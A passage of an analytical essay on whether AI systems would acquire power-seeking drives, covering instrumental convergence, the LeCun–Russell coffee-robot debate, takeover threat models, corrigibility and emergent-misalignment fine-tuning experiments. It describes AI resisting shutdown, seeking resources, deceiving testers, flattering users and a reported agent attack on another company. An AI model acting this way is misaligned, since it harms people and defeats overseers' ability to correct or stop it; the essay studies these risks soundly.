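The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar argument in 2018, in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*. He argues that reasoning in *Homo sapiens* comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is competitive. Humans have domesticated or exterminated less intelligent animals, and technologically advanced societies have enslaved or annihilated others, but Pinker rejects the inference that a smarter AI would do the same to us. He says a designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their ingenuity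 to barbecue themselves for humans to eat. If he is right, the Neanderthals' disappearance may be evidence about evolved apes but not about intelligence as such.

Many people who worry about AI accept the first half of this argument. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) describes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He thinks an AI could be less human-like than a space alien, since an alien would have evolved and would probably care about food, injury and offspring. The dispute is over whether an agent without those concerns would leave other people's resources alone.

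### The robot that fetches coffee

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell and others replied. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions to earn rewards. In the model, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot can press a button to switch off the human.

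Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for the coffee, and the human will switch the robot off on the way with probability $p$. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is $1-p$. If it presses the button, its expected reward is 1, which is higher for any $p > 0$. So the best plan is to press the button, even though nobody gave the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

Zador objected that a real robot would run a risk by attacking people, because they would retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. We can add this risk to the model. If pressing the button has probability $q$ of provoking retaliation that stops the delivery, the delivery succeeds with probability $1-q$, so pressing is better only when $q<p$. With a 1% chance of being switched off and a 20% chance of retaliation, the robot should leave the human alone.

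This fairly corrects the idea that a machine would turn violent over any small obstacle. But the robot in this version behaves well because people are strong enough to punish it. A more capable robot, for which $q$ was below 1%, would press the button. Zador also said that an all-powerful robot could protect itself harmlessly, for instance with a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

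### Strange goals and ordinary resources

Russell's example is a special case of a general argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's example is a robot that only wants to play good chess. It can't play if somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. It would also resist anyone who tried to make it care about checkers, because it would play less chess if it did. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he adds that the robot would gain from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, and that its goal gives it no reason not to rob a bank. He compares the robot to a human sociopath fixated on chess.

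Omohundro also responds to the objection that only evolved creatures have drives. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he says his argument applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies and committees. A company is a reasonable example, since it never evolved a fear of death and still tries to stay in business, although the people who run it have evolved drives of their own. There are exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, but he thinks few real systems would be like that.

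Bostrom's general claim, which he calls instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because these would help with many final goals in many situations. Machines needn't pursue them as people do. Humans usually value survival for its own sake, whereas a program that can copy itself may have no reason to protect a particular computer, provided that something with the same goals keeps running. Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns, for example, to avoid trouble and not because they feel an urge to file.

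So an agent could have final goals that no human shares and still need what humans need, like the painters who needed the well. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that wants only to calculate the decimal places of pi. Pi has no last digit, so more computers would always help, and computers take up land and use electricity and metals. In his *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro lists space, time, free energy and matter as basic resources that are useful for almost all goals. Motives also made no difference in the competition model for the Meuse Basin.

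On this argument, a machine has a reason to want resources, but not necessarily a decisive one. It might trade for them, which Omohundro lists as an option along with theft and murder, or find that it has enough. An instrumental goal also lapses when it stops being useful, whereas a person who craves status may keep seeking it long after it stops doing them any good. On this point, Zador and LeCun are right that evolved drives are more dangerous.

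It is hard to say how often power would be worth seeking. Suppose an agent can reach one possible future if it lets people switch it off, and can choose among nine others if it stays on. If we pick its goals at random, so that each of the ten futures is equally likely to be its favourite, it will prefer to stay on 90% of the time. But developers don't pick goals at random. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, complains that nobody in the 2019 debate saw that the question was one of probability. He thinks they should have argued about how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, given the goals the agent might have, or how likely it is that training would teach it to seek power. The two probabilities can differ because training doesn't always find the best plan.

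Arepo (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*. Arepo, who does not claim to be an expert, argues that writers have defined instrumental convergence too vaguely for it to make real predictions, and that on its best interpretation it describes AI behaviour poorly. Russell's toy model is precise enough to avoid the objection about vagueness, but it doesn't show how often real situations resemble it.

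### LeCun's answer

LeCun told Russell that he understood instrumental convergence but thought it would matter only if people able to build superintelligent machines were foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Cars without brakes would kill people, he said, but nobody would be stupid enough to build them.

He gave several reasons. The robot has no further use for self-preservation once it has delivered the coffee. Designers can put safeguards into its objective and add more when problems appear, much as societies use education and laws to correct people. This should be easier with machines because designers can change their objectives directly. Even a very intelligent machine would be open to physical attack, and a second machine built only to stop it would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

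The first reason holds for a single errand but not for a standing order. Suppose the designers make harming a human cost the robot as much as losing 50 cups of coffee. If the robot expects to deliver $N$ more cups, and being switched off would lose all of them, pressing the button still pays when

$$pN>50.$$

A robot with one cup to deliver will never press it, but a robot with 10,000 cups left to deliver and a 1% chance of being switched off will, because it stands to lose 100 cups on average. The designers could set a much larger penalty or forbid harm altogether, but they would then need to define harm well enough that the robot couldn't get around the definition. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective.

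Pinker has a different reason for not expecting such mistakes. He thinks interpreting what a speaker means is part of intelligence, so he finds it absurd that an AI could be brilliant enough to rewire brains but misunderstand a simple request. Current language models do interpret most requests sensibly, which supports him. But a machine could know exactly what its makers meant and still pursue something else, because understanding a request is different from wanting to carry it out as intended. Pinker himself warns in the same article against confusing beliefs with desires.

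LeCun said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, when bad effects emerged, and he considered this an ordinary correction. Russell answered that Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system connected to billions of people, which LeCun said only the extremely stupid would do. When LeCun claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such", Russell pointed to climate change, which nobody designed, and to fossil fuel companies that were powerful enough to resist correction.

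The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, raised the question I think matters most, whether people would still have time to correct a mistake.

He said that mistakes had stayed small and local while agents were weak, but that more powerful agents can exploit a badly chosen objective more easily and do more damage before anyone reacts. He thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to take even that risk with humanity's survival.

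LeCun's recent statements put more weight on control. In August 2025, Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" to counter its tendency to seek more control (Rogelberg 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own plan, objective-driven AI, in which designers would hardwire a system so that it could act only to complete the objectives people gave it, subject to guardrails. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts*, he considers submission to humans and empathy the most important guardrails, and calls them the AI equivalent of instincts or drives. This is consistent with his 2019 position that machines have only the drives people build into them, but it makes safety depend on building in the right drives, which is more demanding than leaving out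 the wrong ones.

By October 2026 LeCun, who had left Meta to found AMI Labs, had "zero concerns" about rogue AI incidents, including the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do". He may be right that better engineering would have prevented the attack. But if the agents broke into another company as a step towards a task, that is the behaviour Russell described, and it required no instinct for domination. Later that month, in Seoul, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. His point about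 current AI would no longer hold if AI became capable enough.

### Selection without biology

Zador and LeCun's premise that AI never went through natural selection may also stop being true. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that selection requires variation, a way for traits to carry over between generations, and differences in how widely the variants spread, so it can happen without genes or sex. AI systems could meet all three conditions, because companies build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and copy the versions that do well.

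Suppose that 1% of the AI agents in use are slightly more ruthless than the rest, and that this wins them business, so their numbers grow 5% faster in each round of upgrades. They would make up about 57% of all agents after 100 rounds and over 99% after 200. This could happen even if nobody wanted ruthless agents, as long as customers preferred their results.

Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. He calls such traits selfish because they help the agents spread at others' expense, whether or not the agents have selfish feelings. Evolution also produces cooperation, for example through kinship and reciprocity. He doubts these mechanisms would protect people, because an AI has more in common with other AIs than with humans and may have little to gain from trading favours with someone much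 less capable.

However, people do the selecting, at least for now, and they can select for good behaviour. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the tame ones. If customers can spot a deceitful agent and refuse to use it, deceit will become rarer. The argument is strongest where people can't see a harmful trait, or where a company or army would lose too much to its rivals by giving it up. Hendrycks himself proposes carefully designing agents' motivations, limiting what they can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

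### Giving AI the feelings of mammals

If a lack of evolved drives doesn't make machines safe, designers might do better to build some in. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay propose something like this in *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), where they suggest that human values combine three things: values we share with other mammals, human powers of thought, and thousands of years of social and cultural change. Neuroscientists can study the mammalian part in many species, so it might give designers a firmer starting point for an AI's goals than a list of moral rules.

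Sarma and Hay draw on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems in mammalian brains: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Their proposal is nearly the opposite of Zador and LeCun's, since it would use part of our evolutionary inheritance to make AI safer. An AI with something like care would have a reason to protect people even when it gained nothing, and people would find its motives easier to understand than the pi calculator's.

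Copying the whole set would be reckless, because fear and rage are among the emotions that make animals dangerous. Copying care would not guarantee safety either. As mammals, Neanderthals and modern humans presumably had all seven systems, yet someone butchered the women at Goyet. Mammals direct care mainly at their own young. According to The Decoder, LeCun pointed out in his reply to Hinton that parental instinct has the side effect of making humans and many other species inclined to protect others too, but this wider concern is usually weaker. Designers who gave a machine mammalian care would also have to direct it at humans, and mammals offer no ready example of a parent whose strongest attachment is to another species.

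## The claim that AI drives will be alien

Designers could give a machine something like a mammal's care for its young only if they could choose its motives, and Yudkowsky and Soares think they can't. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), they argue that training will instead produce motives that nobody chose and no human has ever had. LeCun and Zador are reassured that AI has no evolutionary past, but this alarms Yudkowsky and Soares because they think evolution also gave humans their kindness.

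### The argument step by step

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticised the book in November 2025 in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. On his reading, the core argument has four steps:

1. Anything like current training methods will leave an AI with a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
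2. What those drives favour most is a world that humans would find basically worthless.
3. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, could take over and reshape the world to suit its drives.
4. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with these methods, it will do this, and almost nothing that people value will remain.

In Clearer Thinking's interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares says that an AI using the world's resources for its own ends would tend to kill us as a side effect. His argument resembles Omohundro's argument about resources, but the book also includes a theory of where the AI's final goals would come from.

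Strange drives would do little harm if they were easy to satisfy. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, like the wish to calculate more digits of pi, and so will always have a use for more matter and energy. This is less likely if the AI has few drives. If each drive independently has a 10% chance of being open-ended, an AI with 20 drives has an 88% chance of having at least one that is, but an AI with two has a 19% chance. Carlsmith doesn't think their book gives a strong argument for expecting many drives.

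### Squirrels and sugar

The first step relies heavily on an analogy with natural selection. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the book's online companion, gives the example of squirrels, which hide nuts because they have an urge to. A squirrel that understood winter and wanted above all to pass on its genes might hide them better, but it would need a much more sophisticated brain, and its ancestors had to survive the winter without one. Natural selection therefore favoured an urge that happened to work. Similarly, our ancestors acquired a taste for sugar because it was much easier for genes to produce than a concept of nutrition.

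The taste for sugar is a proxy, meaning that it usually accompanies what natural selection favours but isn't the same thing. Our ancestors who liked sweet food ate well, but now that we can manufacture sweets, the same taste makes us ill. Soares gives birth control as another example, since natural selection shaped people to reproduce and people then invented ways not to. He concludes that a small deviation in training can become a large one when a mind is clever enough to create new options.

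Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are like natural selection, because they reward behaviour without knowing what produces it. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 conversations and rewards it whenever the user presses a thumbs-up button. In 9,900 of them, users like the answer that helps them most, so a model that aims to help and a model that aims to please do equally well. In the other 100, the helpful answer is unwelcome, and the model that aims to please does better. Training then favours the wrong motive, and this is hard to see from the average score. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that something like this partly explains why chatbots flatter people, including people who are losing touch with reality.

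One weakness of the analogy is that a language model learns what people mean by "helpful" and "honest" in pretraining, before developers reward it for being either. By contrast, natural selection couldn't make early humans want reproductive fitness, because they had no concept of it. Carlsmith thinks learning the concepts first makes them more likely to shape the model's motives. The explanation of the squirrel's urge also fits language models poorly, because unlike squirrels, they don't have to act before they can understand.

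But the chatbots that flattered people already had the concept of helpfulness. According to Soares, a model asked how to help somebody with symptoms of psychosis says to tell them to get some sleep, but in a conversation with such a person, it may tell them they are the chosen one. Having the right concept early makes a good motive possible, but training can still reward a different motive.

Unlike natural selection, developers can also look for bad motives. Carlsmith thinks deliberate tests could have shown quite clearly that early humans didn't value reproductive fitness for its own sake. A tester could have offered them something sweet but not nourishing and watched them eat it. Developers can run tests like this on an AI before it has the power to do much damage, though the tests are less useful if the AI knows about them and behaves well on purpose.

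### Why Neanderthals are close to us and AI is not

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss early hominins in general rather than Neanderthals, but their reasoning implies that Neanderthals were very close to us. Neanderthals and modern humans shared about nine tenths of our evolution since the split from chimpanzees, so either could have used its own brain as a rough model of the other's.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* also argues that the human genome is too small to hold a complete guide to when it is safe to lie. The genome has about 3 billion bases, or some 750 megabytes, and natural selection has to produce a whole brain from it. The simplest way to make somebody who looks like a good friend is to make somebody who really is one, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is partly why humans have real friendships.

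Developers train a model by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's score and then adjusts all the parameters to improve it. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 1,000 times as much as the human genome. A model this size can store so many separate patterns for what to say and when that it may learn to sound friendly without developing anything like friendship.

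The argument is plausible, but a small genome isn't enough to produce kindness. Lions also have small genomes, and they routinely kill other lions' cubs. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example, and they think that if evolution started again from something like a jellyfish, it would almost certainly not produce human values a second time. If so, Neanderthals and modern humans had similar drives because they shared a particular history, and an intelligent octopus could be nearly as strange to us as an AI.

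We also can't be sure that a mostly shared history gave Neanderthals and modern humans the same values. Natural selection could add only a few bits of information per generation to hominins. If we assume five bits and 28 years per generation, each lineage gained about 125,000 bits, or 16 kilobytes, in the roughly 700,000 years after they split. But by the same calculation, natural selection has added only about ten times as much to our lineage since it split from the chimpanzees'. A few kilobytes in the right place might change what an animal cares about. The same values wouldn't have guaranteed peace either, since the people who butchered the Neanderthal women at Goyet were probably Neanderthals too.

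### Predicting people without becoming one

Developers do train AI on an enormous amount of human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* why they don't think this will make AI human-like. They imagine an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say. She needs to know how the drunks differ, but she doesn't need to get drunk herself, and if she did, she might mix them up. Similarly, someone who learns to imitate birds doesn't become much like a bird.

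A language model has no human-like brain to use as a template, so Yudkowsky and Soares think it will learn to predict angry people without becoming angry. They describe the friendly character that users meet as a mask. They think that even if a model were trained only on the kindest things people have ever written, its kindness would be a performance.

The actress shows that a mind can predict a state without being in it, but unlike a language model, she had her own personality and wishes before she walked into the bar. A model's parameters are random before pretraining, so there is no earlier self for the human text to cover up. The machinery that predicts text may have strange wishes of its own or none at all.

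Drunkenness is also a convenient example because it would make her worse at her job, which is less obviously true of kindness. A model that was always kind would predict cruel characters badly, so pretraining does discourage a model from being any one person. But companies then train the model further to play one character consistently, and the argument about predicting many people doesn't cover that stage.

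Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training on human writing makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, they compare this to correcting the typing errors of a million monkeys with typewriters, which would make the monkeys far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* but still leave them no realistic chance. Something can indeed become much more likely and remain very unlikely. But the monkeys type at random, while pretraining rewards a model for predicting human text accurately, so the comparison doesn't show how unlikely a good outcome is.

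They also argue, in *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, that an AI that cared about us in nearly the right way could be terrible. It might care deeply about its creators without caring about what their lives are like. Such an AI might preserve people as though in amber, keep them alive against their will, or give the last generation of humans a modestly comfortable home and take the rest of the universe for itself. This is a further difficulty for Sarma and Hay's proposal.

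I think similar data can partly substitute for a similar process. It clearly can for knowledge, since language models have learned what people mean by honesty. It can also pass on habits. If the excavators at Üçağızlı II are right about contact, one population learned from another how to make tools. But those learners already had hominin desires, so the site can't show whether a learner could acquire desires by being taught. In a language model, pretraining probably makes many human-like motives available, including cruel and foolish ones, and later training affects which of them guide its actions.

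### What current behaviour can show

If training produces alien drives, we might expect to see some of them by now. In November 2025 Carlsmith thought that AI misbehaviour mostly had recognisable motives. When AI systems deceived people or resisted being shut down, they were usually trying to be helpful or harmless, finish a task, or play a familiar character. They may also have come to value power or survival for its own sake. He knew of no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a truly strange goal, though he warned that this could change fast. LeCun said that the agents in the later attack on Hugging Face were doing what they had been asked, which would also be a familiar motive.

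In his essay, Carlsmith uses "human-like" for motives built from human concepts, so a machine that wanted to fill the universe with what we would call paperclips would count as human-like, although no human wants this. Recognisable motives are therefore evidence that we can understand what an AI is doing, which is useful, but they aren't evidence that it is safe.

Soares thinks an AI's good behaviour is weak evidence about its drives, because an AI that cares about the right things and an AI with odd drives that overlap with them would both behave well in training. He compares this to the ancestral environment, where humans who cared about reproduction and humans who only cared about sex and food would both have had plenty of children. He thinks the edge cases, where the two kinds of AI would behave differently, are more informative, and he counts AIs flattering psychotic people as evidence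 of odd drives. Carlsmith objects that people who learn from the bad cases should also learn from the good ones.

We can use Bayes' rule to see who is right. Suppose a demanding test would expose a strange goal 20% of the time if AI motives are alien, and would seem to expose one 5% of the time if they aren't. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the motives are alien by $0.20/0.05 = 4$. A negative result multiplies them by

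$$\frac{0.80}{0.95}\approx 0.84.$$

One negative result barely changes the odds, but ten independent ones would cut them to less than a fifth of what they were. So Carlsmith is right that good behaviour counts as evidence if bad behaviour does. But Soares is right about ordinary conversations, where both kinds of AI would behave well and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. He would also be right about the tests if strange goals only show once an AI is much more capable, because we should then expect negative results today whether or not an AI has such goals.

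### Small errors and strong optimisation

Even if AI drives are strange, the second step of the argument holds only if the world that best satisfies them would be nearly worthless to us. The usual reason for expecting this is the fragility of value, the idea that if a very powerful agent pursues values slightly different from ours as hard as it can, the result will contain almost nothing we care about.

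Suppose a town has 100 hectares to divide between farmland ($f$) and woodland ($w$), and the residents' satisfaction is $\sqrt{fw}$. They would like 50 hectares of each, which gives a score of 50. They hand the land to an AI that has learned to value farmland but not woodland.

| Woodland the AI can clear | Result | Residents' satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 hectares | 60 farmland, 40 woodland | 49 |
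| 40 hectares | 90 farmland, 10 woodland | 30 |
| 49 hectares | 99 farmland, 1 woodland | 10 |
| 50 hectares | 100 farmland, no woodland | 0 |

The AI's values are the same in every row. Because of its mistake, the residents lose 2% of their satisfaction when the AI can do little, and all of it when the AI can do anything it likes.

Even unlimited power needn't be fatal if the AI cares enough about the missing thing in the right way. If it tries to maximise $f^{0.9}w^{0.1}$, it will keep 10 hectares of woodland and the residents' score will be 30. But if it gives 0.51 points for each hectare of farmland and 0.49 for each hectare of woodland, it will clear all the trees, although it seems to value the two almost equally. So we can't tell how bad an error is from its size alone. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* similarly argues that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time may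 not be 95% nice, and may not leave us a fair share of anything.

Carlsmith accepts the fragility of value for the sake of argument, but points out that the theory also applies to people. Each person's values differ from other people's and change over time. If small differences in values are fatal under extreme optimisation, a future completely controlled by a human whose values differ slightly from ours would also be nearly worthless. Either the theory is too strong, or we should be very worried about giving anybody that much power. He grants that AI systems differ from us much more than we differ from one another.

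In his review *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases the book's starting point as the claim that we can infer little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing that evolution or training produced it. If this is true, it applies to our descendants too.

Small differences therefore matter much more under extreme optimisation, but a population can lose everything even without it, as the Neanderthals do in the competition model for the Meuse Basin.

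### Refusing to take over

Carlsmith's main reply is that developers don't need to build what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign, an AI whose values they would trust with the whole future. Carlsmith would rather build AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, such as by escaping human control or resisting a shutdown. Researchers often call such an AI corrigible, meaning that people can correct it.

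A sovereign AI cares about outcomes in the distant future and searches for the best one. Refusing to go rogue can work more like refusing to lie. An honest person won't tell a lie now, even if the truth will lead them to tell five lies later. Carlsmith thinks a motive that rules out certain actions in this way will tolerate errors better, because the AI isn't searching for the most extreme way to satisfy it.

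He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. This AI might still be safe, because schmonesty may rule out all the dangerous lies that come up in practice. People's ideas of honesty also differ in odd cases, and we still trust some of them. Similarly, image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make when somebody alters a picture to fool them, so they evidently don't recognise cats as we do. But they are reliable enough to be useful, even on many pictures unlike those in their training data.

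The rules $y=x$ and $y=x+(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ give the same answers for 1, 2 and 3, but for 10 the first gives 10 and the second gives 514. If an AI were trained only on 1, 2 and 3, we couldn't tell which rule it had learned. Carlsmith thinks the book leans too heavily on this kind of worry, because machine learning systems often give sensible answers in new cases even though many rules fit any training data. He wants an argument that a slightly wrong version of corrigibility would lead to a catastrophe, and he hasn't seen one.

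He also disputes that one ambitious drive would be enough to make an AI attempt a takeover. Let $A$ be how much the AI would gain from a successful takeover compared with its best permitted option, $F$ how much it would lose if it failed, $I$ how strongly it objects to the actions involved, and $p$ its chance of success. It attempts a takeover if

$$pA-(1-p)F-I>0.$$

If $A$ is 10, $F$ is 5 and $I$ is 2, it won't try unless its chance of success is above about 47%. But as $p$ approaches 1, the consequences of failure stop mattering, and only an objection stronger than 10 would hold it back. Carlsmith's reply is therefore most convincing for AI systems of intermediate ability, which are the ones he thinks human researchers are most responsible for making safe. The book is mainly about superintelligence, for which the inequality leaves much less room for error.

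### What Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith thinks it is quite plausible that AI motives will be alien, and he found some of the private reasoning that researchers have published from AI models fairly creepy. Alien motives would be hard to predict, and they would make it harder to rule out that an AI is only pretending to behave well. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human machines to refuse power if their drives are strange.

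Some of the difficulties would arise with any motives. Companies will want some AI systems to pursue long-term goals, such as making money over several years, and those goals will conflict with the rules against going rogue. An AI that won't lie may look for a way to gain power without lying, and if developers add more rules, it may find another gap. Like the coffee robot, it may also break rules that carry too little weight, while rules with too much weight may make it too cautious to be useful. Even an AI with perfectly human standards of virtue might find a route to power that looks virtuous. So making AI more human-like would make it easier to predict, but not necessarily safe.

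The two sides also disagree about how unfamiliar the dangerous situations will be. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be constantly in situations radically unlike its training, because it is more intelligent and has more options. Carlsmith thinks developers could increase an AI's intelligence and its options separately. They would make it more capable only while it had no way to do serious harm, test it thoroughly at its new level, and only then give it more freedom.

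This would help, because developers would release the same AI they had tested. But it depends on the company being willing to wait and on the AI not deceiving its testers. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems of intermediate ability can do enough safety research in the meantime for people to find a better way to build more powerful ones. If the strange drives remain, he wants people to have an alternative to building a superintelligence that has them.

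## Language models and the human characters they learn from text

Yudkowsky and Soares think the friendly character users meet is only a mask, but Marks and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, think this character explains most of what an AI assistant does. Under their persona selection model, post-training draws out and refines the Assistant, one of the personas that the language model learned in pretraining. If this is right, an assistant's motives come largely from the people and fictional characters in its training text, and people can predict its behaviour roughly as they would predict a person's.

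### The assistant as a character

AI assistants sometimes talk as if they had bodies and ancestors. When somebody asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seem to get worse when it does. Developers would be unlikely to reward this behavior, so Marks and colleagues think it comes from what the model learned about how people react under pressure.

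This is better evidence about speech than about motives, since a model could copy the way people talk about panic and ancestors without copying anything that guides its actions. Experiments that alter the training text are more useful. Marks and colleagues cite work by Tice and others (2026), who found that adding descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to the pretraining text made the assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of AI behaving well made it behave better.

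Another study they cite found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how far a model is acting as the Assistant. Helpful, professional humans lie near the Assistant's end of this scale, and models pushed towards the other end seem to stop identifying as AI. The same scale exists before post-training, when it separates kinds of people. Post-training therefore seems to set the model's position on a scale it had already learned from human writing.

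### Insecure code and its side effects

The hardest tests of the persona account have been fine-tuning experiments, in which researchers train a finished model further on a small set of examples. In 2025 Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the new version did so more than 80% of the time. The new version also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary. Some answers said that humans should be enslaved by AI. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

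They also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have the effect, so further training alone was not the cause. Fine-tuning on insecure code that the examples presented as educational did not have the effect either. The second control is more informative, because the code was just as insecure and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed.

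The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Each kind of bad advice produced broad misalignment, while good advice on the same subjects did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice, which is worrying because subtle errors are harder to spot in a training set.

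In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the code experiment on four models. Another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 | 93 | 82 | 61 |
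| Qwen3.5 | 89 | 84 | 54 |

Training on insecure code did the most harm in every case, but the two Qwen models from Alibaba also got somewhat worse after training on secure code. The zero result in the original controls may therefore not hold for every model.

### Why a villain would explain it

On the persona account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. Suppose a model's predictions start by giving a weight of 99% to a well-meaning programmer and 1% to a malicious one. The well-meaning programmer leaves a security hole in 2% of programs, and the malicious one in 50%. After one faulty program, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the malicious programmer to

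$$\frac{0.01\times0.50}{0.01\times0.50+0.99\times0.02}\approx 20\%.$$

After a second example of insecure code, the weight on the malicious programmer is 86%, and after a third it is over 99%. A malicious programmer is also more likely to want to hurt people in other ways, so the change spreads beyond code. If the user had asked for insecure code to use in a class, both programmers would have supplied it and the weight would have stayed at 1%, which matches the result of the educational control. Real fine-tuning is much less tidy, and Marks and colleagues think that treating it strictly as an update on evidence goes too far.

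Researchers have also found something like the villain inside models. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many distinct features, to look for features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and several others respond to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. The effect also appeared when training gave models only a score, with no villain's words to copy, which suggests that the character was already in the models.

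*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this more directly, because its researchers found the relevant internal directions before any harmful training.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the kind of writing the villain came from. They found features like Wang's in four openly available models. In Google's Gemma 3, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. They then searched a million web documents, and those that activated these features most included fan pages about fictional villains, first-person accounts of abuse, and sarcastic blog posts about politics. The search shows what the features respond to, but not that these documents created them, and the companies' real training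 data isn't public.

Fine-tuning on the human stories that might supply the villain mostly didn't bring it out. Training on cleaned-up versions of the documents produced at most about 5% misaligned answers, and in that case nearly a third of the answers were incoherent. But when an AI model turned the same documents into new question-and-answer pairs, training on the pairs made about 10% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, with few incoherent answers. Pairs based on random documents produced only 4% misaligned answers, so the villainous content mattered as well as the format.

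Vetter and colleagues suggest that the question-and-answer pairs attach an existing character to the Assistant's role, which a web page about a villain doesn't do. This reading seems reasonable, though they couldn't separate the effect of the format from that of AI-written prose. If it is right, a model can learn about many murderers in pretraining without its assistant taking on their character.

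### Rival explanations

One rival explanation needs no characters at all. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that harmful training affects a prompt more if the original model already represents that prompt as similar to the training examples. They recorded the internal activity that the harmful examples produced in the untrained model and calculated its average. They then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from this average. After fine-tuning, the nearer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. (A correlation of −1 would mean that harmfulness fell with every increase in distance.)

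The correlation is impressive because the researchers could measure the distance before any harmful training. But it is probably weaker for a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the network where the correlation was strongest.

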